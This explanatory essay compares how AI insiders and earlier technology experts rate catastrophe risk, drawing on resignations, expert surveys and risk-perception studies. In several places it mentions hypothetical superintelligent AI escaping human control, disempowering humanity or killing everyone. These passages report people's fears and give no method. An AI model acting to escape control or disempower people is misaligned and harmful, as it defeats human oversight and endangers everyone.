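# Why AI insiders may rate catastrophe risk higher than earlier technology experts did

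## The claim to be explained and the terms it uses

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. Anthropic, OpenAI (where Coxon had worked before) and Google DeepMind are among the frontier companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that is smarter than the sharpest human minds. He added that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

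Evan Hubinger backed him less than an hour and a half later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of such posts. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, even when the systems are smarter than their makers. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He estimated the chance at more than 10 percent "within the next decade" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

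Both men were warning about future AI, not the systems people use today. Hubinger soon added that current models pose a "low" risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. The 10 percent was Hubinger's personal view, not a company estimate, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

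The statement is still surprising coming from Hubinger, because people generally expect the builders of a technology to defend its safety. Builders know the safeguards, chose the work, and make money from it. Experts in earlier technologies mostly fitted that expectation, and in the best-known studies of risk perception they judged nuclear power and chemicals safer than the public did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Axios reports that many who read Hubinger's post took it for a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, which suggests they found it hard to take at face value.

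### Who counts as an insider

An AI insider, in the broad sense, is anyone who builds or studies advanced AI for a living. This includes at least three groups, who could have different reasons for worry.

Frontier company staff work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals, and many of them work on making models more capable. Coxon did so in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Safety specialists study how AI could go wrong and how to prevent it, and they work in universities and non-profits as well as in companies. Hubinger belongs to both groups. Published AI researchers at large are a much bigger group, made up of people who write papers for the leading AI conferences and journals. Many of them have never worked on a frontier model or on safety.

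By "the people building AI", Coxon meant staff at frontier companies, and his evidence was what colleagues had told him. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers share it, though he noted that his own job there had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These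 accounts don't show what share of staff hold the belief, and people who disagree have little reason to join a thread like the one where others voiced it.

A set of filmed interviews has the same difficulty. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of the three companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The report also cites a survey of published researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median answer was also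 10 percent. The two figures come from different populations and answer different questions, so they don't establish a single view among AI researchers. An explanation that works for one, such as worried people seeking out safety jobs, may not work for the other.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a sympathetic post on his personal blog, Goedecke uses "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" almost interchangeably to mean someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. He says so in a footnote. But this loose vocabulary makes the sentence "AI researchers believe AI might kill everyone" true by definition, regardless of what people who research AI think.

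### Ranking, rating and probability

People can also express a judgment of risk in several ways, which matters a lot when comparing AI insiders with experts from earlier decades.

The simplest way to rate risks is to rank hazards from most to least dangerous. A ranking doesn't show how large each risk is. An engineer who ranks nuclear power below motorcycles has not said how dangerous either is, and a biologist could rank AI below pandemics while giving each a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. Some of the best-known comparisons between experts and the public use rankings.

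Surveys of the public more often use a rating scale. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. The share was 63 percent for AI escaping human control. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of the danger, and respondents decide for themselves what "somewhat likely" means.

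Hubinger gave a probability, which is a number attached to an event. If his "more than 10 percent" means 12 percent, he thinks humanity is far more likely than not to survive the decade, and he might reasonably choose an answer weaker than "somewhat likely" to YouGov's question. That would put him in the less worried half of the country. But a respondent who chose "somewhat likely" might, if asked for a number, say 30 percent or 3 percent. Solely because the answers take different forms, we can't tell from these data whether Hubinger is more or less alarmed than the average American.

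Ordinary verbs such as "could" cause a milder version of the same problem. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone includes no probability, so it is compatible with one chance in two and with one in a thousand. When newspapers write of a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill all humans, the literal meaning is a 10 percent chance that this is possible. Hubinger presumably meant a 10 percent chance that it will happen.

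### What a number like 10 percent means

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. An insurer can count past burglaries to estimate that one house in 200 will be burgled next year, but AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count. People in AI circles informally call a person's probability of extinction or a comparable disaster p(doom).

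Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary. They are traditionally defined through bets. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10 percent should regard 10 dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event occurs. A person's probabilities must also be consistent, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and no event can be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Finally, one can check a forecaster's record by seeing whether about a tenth of the events to which she gave 10 percent happened.

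Most of the usual ways to test a probability estimate fail when the event is human extinction. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet or compare the forecasts. Drake Thomas of Anthropic came close to offering a different kind of bet when he wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival, but that shows how much he values survival, not how likely he thinks extinction is. Survival wouldn't settle much either. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent gives survival a 90 percent chance, and someone who puts it at 1 percent gives survival a 99 percent chance. If humanity is alive in 2036, that will favor the lower estimate by a ratio of only 99 to 90, or 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

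The same probability can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. A hydrologist with two centuries of records and a newcomer to the valley who is guessing may both give a 10 percent chance of a flood next year. One more dry season would barely change the hydrologist's estimate, while a talk with a neighbour might halve the newcomer's. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, which makes it more like the newcomer's estimate. Some insiders decline to give a figure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, although he found the pace of development terrifying.

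### Why the published figures do not line up

Estimates by prominent insiders circulate as if they were readings on one scale. They differ in what is supposed to happen and by when.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none stated | Axios |
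| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none stated | SMARTmania |

Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, but there are others, such as a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. Amodei's 25 percent must therefore be at least as large as his own probability of extinction, and it could be much larger. He and Hubinger may agree completely. Goedecke has little patience for such distinctions, arguing that someone who expected AI to kill 99 percent of humanity would want the same policies as someone who expected it to kill everybody. He is probably right about the policies, but it doesn't follow that a probability of extinction and a probability of things going really badly can be treated as the same measure. The gap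 between "everyone dies" and "humans lose power" is also much wider than the gap between 99 and 100 percent of humanity dying.

Time spans matter just as much. If a risk has the same probability *h* in every year, the probability that it strikes at some point in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a constant yearly rate, a 10 percent risk over ten years is therefore about 1.05 percent a year, 65 percent over a century and only about 4 percent over four years. The summary at the head of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which has about four years left. The article itself gives the right period, but at a constant yearly rate, people who read only the summary would think the risk was more than twice as great as the one he stated.

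A constant rate is the wrong model because, on Hubinger's account, the danger arrives with superintelligence. His figure is closer to the product of two probabilities: that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and that it kills everyone if they do. Someone who gives 20 percent to the first and 50 percent to the second arrives at 10 percent, as does someone who gives 80 percent and 12.5 percent. They would report the same p(doom) despite disagreeing about how fast AI is progressing and how hard alignment is. Some warnings address only the second probability. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he also sees a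 "meaningful risk" of such a loss in the very near term, but he attached no number to the phrase.

### Three questions, and what a cause can prove

The first question is whether AI insiders really do rate catastrophe risk higher than earlier technology experts did. The contrast might partly result from comparing rankings of existing technologies with probabilities for a future one, or from treating the most outspoken safety specialists as representative of a whole profession. The second question is what causes the high figures, to the extent that they are real. Insiders may know things that outsiders do not, or they may have no record of past operation to reassure them. Worried people may be more likely to enter the field, or people may become worried through their colleagues once they join. Warnings may be good for business. Or insiders may have an outlook on society that leads them to notice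 this danger rather than others.

The remaining question is whether any such cause would discredit the belief, which people often confuse with the question of what caused it. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching the stock market. The L.A. Times describes cynics who suspect the companies of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors. Even if they are right about the motive, AI might still be deadly. Concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here means relating to origins). For example, if a child believes that the Earth is round only because she adores her teacher, her reason is poor but her belief is still true.

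Coxon's finances settle little, because they bear on his honesty but not directly on what a superintelligence would do. His defenders can point out that he left Anthropic before his shares there vested. Critics can point out that he kept his shares in OpenAI, although in November he promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

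If a person would have come to believe in AI catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, her belief gives other people no evidence of danger. In the same way, a driver with nothing else to go on learns nothing about the fuel from a gauge stuck at half, though the tank may well be half full. Her belief may also be true, and to infer from its origin that it is false would be the genetic fallacy.

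Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger. She divides the probability of the warning if the danger is real by its probability if the danger is not real, then multiplies her starting odds by that ratio to get her new odds. If she starts at odds of 1 to 99 and thinks an insider is three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one, she ends at 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent. If the ratio is 1, as with the stuck gauge, her odds don't change.

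A sincere belief can still have a low ratio. Goedecke argues that people who have described the same fears for two decades, since long before there were any shares to sell, deserve to be treated as sincere. That seems fair, and it is a good answer to the charge of lying. But someone can sincerely hold a belief that she absorbed from her friends and would have absorbed whether or not it was true. The same test applies to reassurance. If an executive believes AI is safe, but would have believed it on any evidence because his company sells AI, his belief is not evidence that AI is safe.

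The exception also applies only to testimony. Hubinger said that he puts the risk above 10 percent and that nobody at Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The weight the percentage deserves depends on how he arrived at it. An outsider can examine the second claim by asking to see a plan, without knowing anything about Hubinger.

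## How earlier experts rated the risks of their own technologies

The idea that experts are calmer than the public about technology comes largely from a study that three psychologists, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, ran in Oregon in the late 1970s. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they reported how four groups of Americans judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, swimming and spray cans. Three groups were lay people: college students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), and business and professional people from the Active Club (a community service organisation). The fourth group was 15 professional risk assessors.

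All participants considered the risk of dying from each item across American society as a whole. They ranked the items, rated the least risky one 10, and rated the rest in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the lowest item. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it 20th.

| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation of risk ratings with yearly deaths |
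|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Risk experts | 15 | 20 | 0.92 |

The experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did, but police work and mountain climbing as much less risky. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth in risk and considered pesticides and spray cans far safer than the League members and students did.

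### What people counted as risk

The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with the ratings. The experts' ratings correlated so closely with these estimates that the researchers concluded the experts had treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths. Lay people evidently considered other things besides deaths.

Lay people misjudge how many deaths occur in an ordinary year, but those mistakes don't explain their fear of nuclear power. In experiments described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and League members thought that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. The researchers also asked how much worse a disastrous year would be than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in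 a disastrous year, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The US government's reactor safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Disaster potential seemed to explain most or all of the gap between nuclear power's place in the lay rankings and its yearly deaths.

All four groups then rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, controllable and dreaded it was. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They did not see X-rays that way, although X-rays also expose people to radiation. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that nuclear power got its reputation from nuclear weapons. They could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and deadliness and people's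 estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

The experts described the hazards much as everyone else did, and they too rated nuclear power as dreaded and hard to control. But none of the nine qualities was related to the experts' ratings of risk. So although the two groups saw nuclear power similarly, they disagreed about whether those qualities counted as part of "risk".

Experts track expected deaths, while the public also gives weight to dread, novelty and lack of control. This became the standard explanation of the expert–lay gap, but it gives no reason to expect experts to be calm about AI. A 10 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, gives 800 million expected deaths, enough to put AI above everything on the Oregon list. The experts ranked nuclear power low because its estimated death toll was low. If they had accepted Hubinger's probability, the same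 method would have made them more alarmed about AI than about motorcycles or handguns. The explanation does not cover why he and other insiders arrive at such a high probability.

### How much fifteen people can show

The 15 experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. Because they were not a panel of nuclear engineers, their ranking doesn't show how the people who built reactors rated the risk. A modern equivalent would be a panel of professional risk analysts rating the risks of AI. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, question whether the 15 were truly experts and think it highly unlikely that they had expert knowledge of hazards as different as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

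Wright and his co-authors also point out that the experts gave higher risk ratings than each of the three lay groups to 26 of the 30 items, a result that rarely appears in summaries of the study. The higher ratings may simply mean that the experts saw bigger differences between hazards, because each rating was a multiple of whatever the person considered least risky. Slovic and his colleagues did find that the experts used a much wider range of numbers. The study therefore doesn't show whether the experts thought life in general was more or less dangerous than lay people did, though it does show that they ranked nuclear power lower.

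Experts' agreement with risk estimates is weak evidence that they were right about nuclear power. Researchers can count the victims of car crashes or handguns, but the estimates for power plants came from uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. An expert who agreed with such an estimate may only have been agreeing with other experts.

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared experts with lay people, and concluded that there was little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Only the Oregon study had checked experts' judgments of the size of risks against actual deaths. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) describes a different weakness in the later studies, whose experts differed from the public in more than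 expertise. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug, for example, 93 percent of the computer experts were men, against 63 percent of the lay group, and 88 percent were highly educated, against 41 percent. Sex and education are associated with risk ratings even among people with no special knowledge of the hazard.

I would put Rowe and Wright's conclusion more narrowly.

Six of the nine studies found that experts rated the risks lower than lay people did. Because the two groups also differed in sex or education, nobody can attribute the gap to expertise. A historical comparison with AI insiders can still use the finding that earlier experts were calmer, but not the claim that they were calmer because they knew more.

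Two of the nine studies found no such gap between experts and lay people. In one, managers responsible for preventing losses on North Sea oil and gas platforms saw the hazards there much as lay people did. In the other, professional analysts and undergraduates gave similar ratings of countries' political risk.

In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tried to give experts a fairer test by comparing university students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely people are to die. The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures, and both groups overestimated the chance of dying from the conditions they were asked about.

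To avoid mismatched groups, Thomson and her colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Each man rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk). The pilots gave clearly lower ratings to five of them, including bird strikes (30 against the trainees' 46), electrical failures (30 against 50) and lightning (49 against 69). For the other eight, such as striking a wire or losing power, the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably.

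Four of the five incidents that worried the pilots less than the trainees were among the rarest, and the pilots' ratings matched the true relative frequencies better. This is decent evidence that experience can lower fear by making people judge risks more accurately, though the pilots were also about eleven years older. But pilots with more flying hours chose the risky option more often in hypothetical scenarios, and Thomson and her colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason.

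Slovic and colleagues warned that experts who go beyond their data may be as overconfident as anyone else. In one experiment, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Slovic and colleagues therefore declined to say whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power judged its risks more accurately.

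### Experts on the risks they manage

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, rejects much of the psychometric paradigm, the standard approach that grew out of the Oregon work and explains perceived risk through ratings of qualities such as dread. Sjöberg argues that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little and that researchers have not measured dread properly.

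He also narrows the claim about experts. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* he concludes that experts see risks much as the public does and rate them at about the same level, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate drastically lower.

In a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but rated radon as high as the public did, according to CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018). Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The experts understood the physics of both dangers, so knowledge of radiation alone can't explain their low ratings of nuclear technology. Responsibility could explain the difference, since the nuclear industry doesn't produce the radon in houses. But radon causes many deaths from lung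 cancer and nuclear waste has caused very few, so experts who rated hazards by counting deaths would have given the same answers.

Sjöberg's rule, that people responsible for a risk usually see it as small, gives a sharper prediction about AI than the Oregon study does. It implies that Hubinger, who leads a team responsible for managing the risk of an AI catastrophe, should be among the most reassuring people on the subject, but he puts that risk above 10 percent.

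### Field and employer

Experts on a single hazard also disagree with one another, partly according to who employs them. In a survey published in 1992, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked members of the Society of Toxicology and lay people about chemicals. As Thomson and colleagues summarise the result, the toxicologists saw similar risks in chemicals and prescription drugs, while lay people viewed chemicals negatively and the drugs positively. But toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal tests can predict a chemical's effects on humans.

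In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found a similar split over nuclear waste among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those in business consulting, federal organisations or private research laboratories.

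Both surveys could reflect a tendency to judge a technology more leniently when it pays one's salary. The results could also arise without this bias, if chemists who think chemicals are safe are more willing to work for chemical companies. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, though, employees of a company that sells a technology should be less worried about it than academics in the same field. High estimates of the probability of catastrophe are therefore more surprising from staff at frontier companies than from university researchers.

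### When scientists worry more

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, partly reversed the usual difference between experts and the public. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele et al., 2007) compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 adults reached by telephone. About 30 percent of the researchers were concerned that the technology might cause new health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public. The public worried more than the researchers about losing privacy and jobs.

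These researchers were judging their own technology, so they are a closer precedent for AI insiders than the Oregon experts are. They were also judging it early, when toxicologists had done little work on what tiny particles do in the body, and people in the laboratory were well placed to notice that gap. Still, the differences are small, and most of the researchers expressed neither concern. The harms were pollution and illness, which are far less severe than extinction.

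Climate change is a much larger reversal. In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society. Climate change was a very serious problem to 77 percent of them, compared with about a third of the American public in Pew's polling around that time. Scientists' views also vary by specialty. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. Of the 77 climatologists who published mostly on climate, 75 said yes, compared with 47 percent of economic geologists, who study oil, ores and other resources that people extract. The question was about causes, not danger, but someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet has less reason to fear further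 emissions.

Unlike nuclear engineers, climatologists study a hazard that other people produce, so their alarm doesn't break the rule that people play down the risks of their own work. AI safety specialists outside AI companies are in a similar position. Hubinger is harder to classify because he studies the hazard from inside one of the companies producing it.

In the same Pew survey, scientists were less worried than the public about genetically modified food, which is the more familiar pattern. Eighty-eight percent of them said it was generally safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. The association's members come from every branch of science, so very few could have had a stake in modified crops, and self-interest is a poor explanation for most of the gap. The same scientists were more worried than the public about the climate, so neither a general fondness for technology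 nor a general tendency to play down danger can explain both answers.

### What the earlier experts provide as a baseline

For technologies already in use, such as nuclear power and industrial chemicals, people who worked on them or managed their risks usually rated those risks lower than the public did. This part of the contrast with AI has good support, but it only shows the direction of the difference. The studies collected rankings, ratings and shares of people who were concerned. None of them asked reactor engineers or toxicologists for the probability that their technology would kill most of humanity, so there is no historical p(doom) to compare with Hubinger's. The claim that AI insiders rate risk higher than earlier experts did can therefore only mean that they rate it higher relative to the public of their day, on a question that both experts and the public answered.

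Experts' tendency to rate the risks of their own technology lower than the public does is weaker when the technology is still new. The nanotechnology researchers were slightly more concerned than the public about health and pollution, and some of the biologists who developed recombinant DNA in the 1970s warned about its risks themselves. The tendency doesn't apply to scientists who study a danger without producing it. Climatology is the better precedent for them.

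How unusual the AI case is therefore depends on which insiders are worried. High figures from independent safety specialists alone would resemble climate scientists' warnings and need little explanation. If engineers who build the models at frontier companies also give high figures, and higher ones than the public does, their answers differ from what industry toxicologists and physicists in private laboratories told researchers about their own fields.

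## Whether AI researchers are more alarmed than the public

Most of what we know about published AI researchers' fears comes from one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts has run it since 2016 among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In its most quoted question, respondents estimate how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

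The first round used a slightly different question. Respondents imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assigned probabilities to five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5 percent for the worst effect. Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, reported the same median for extinction or disempowerment in the second round. AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although respondents had answered in December 2024.

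| Round | Respondents | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

The mean answer in the latest round was 18.3 percent, up from 16.2 percent in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions. In earlier rounds, one alternative covered only the next hundred years and another asked about humans failing to control AI. Across the three versions in 2024, 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, and 26 percent answered at least 25 percent.

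The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once slightly more than half of them give at least 10 percent. Grace had already noticed in 2022 that the middle of the distribution was close to this divide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. The 2024 figure of 51 percent is at the top of that range, and the mean rose by only two percentage points.

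Researchers also disagree far more than a single median shows. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed 1,321 of the 2023 answers to compare them with answers from language models. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' estimates ran from 0 to 70 percent. The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16 percent. Both figures are fair summaries of the same answers, although neither represents a view that researchers share.

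People who quote the survey often leave out disempowerment. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, described the median view as something like a 10 percent chance that "this technology kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. The year before, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Low response and slanted wording could both inflate the figures. But the bias would have to be very large for AI researchers to be as calm about AI as industry toxicologists were about chemicals.

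### Why "somewhat likely" has no percentage

In YouGov's poll of October 2025, 53 percent of American adults called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A similar share of researchers, 51 percent, gave a probability of at least 10 percent. These figures would show that the two groups are equally worried only if members of the public start to call an outcome "somewhat likely" at a probability of about 10 percent.

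The poll doesn't show what probability respondents meant by the phrase. If they meant 25 percent or more, the matching share of researchers is 26 percent, and the public is about twice as likely to be that worried. If they meant anything above 1 percent, researchers are probably more worried than the public. The outcomes also differ, since ESPAI includes disempowerment, which need not count as destroying humanity.

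Even professionals who write such phrases disagree about what they mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who led the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Poll respondents haven't discussed the wording with one another as the analysts had, and they also have to fit their opinions into the few answers the pollster offers.

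An answer such as "moderate risk" is even harder to convert into a probability, because in ordinary speech "risk" covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Two people may both think extinction has one chance in a hundred, but one may call the risk moderate because the chance is small, while the other calls it extreme because everyone would die. A pollster would record a large difference between them.

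*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University in which the audience at an event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the ESPAI question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, roughly three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The audience was not a representative sample of the public, and the organisers had added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers. Still, the result shows that people outside AI research can be far more alarmed than the typical researcher.

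Preferences about AI policy are easier to compare, because nobody has to translate words into numbers. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster than the current pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent. The American public seems keener to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, 83 percent wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. That answer combines two policies, and people may want either because they worry about jobs or deepfakes, so support for slowing down is a poor measure of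 how much they fear catastrophe.

### Expecting good while fearing disaster

AI researchers are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were more than a thousand US-based people who had published on AI, and that the public sample was more than five thousand members of Pew's panel.

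Loakman and Lin found a similar gap in a smaller survey, mostly of Europeans. Thirty-three percent of 76 practitioners were favourable about AI's long-term impact, compared with 10 percent of 212 members of the public. They recruited through university email lists, social media and personal contacts in industry, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the gap was in the same direction as in the earlier survey, which was conducted on another continent and recruited people differently.

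Pew's and ESPAI's results are compatible, because a person can think a good outcome much more likely than a bad one and still give disaster a substantial probability. From Pew's results alone, one might conclude that AI experts are calmer than the public, as nuclear and chemical experts were in earlier decades, and from ESPAI's alone, one might conclude the opposite.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AI will make life better, a 15 percent chance that it will make little difference and a 10 percent chance that it will end in extinction. If asked which effect she expects, she will answer "positive", but she still has good reason to be afraid. The same is true of a patient who expects to recover from an operation that cures nine people in ten and kills one.

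Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still take the possibility of disaster seriously. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents held both views. Similarly, 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

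The technology site Cybernews found the same mixture among 103 researchers in October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation. Nearly half expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 29 percent expected a bad one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than 40 percent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* So at least a tenth of the researchers must have put the chance that high without expecting AI to be bad for humanity overall.

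Someone can also expect a good outcome without thinking the risk is worth taking. If the researcher in the example thinks extinction would be a hundred times as bad as the better life would be good, a 10 percent chance of extinction outweighs a 75 percent chance of the better life. She could then tell Pew that she expects a positive effect and still vote for a ban on superintelligence.

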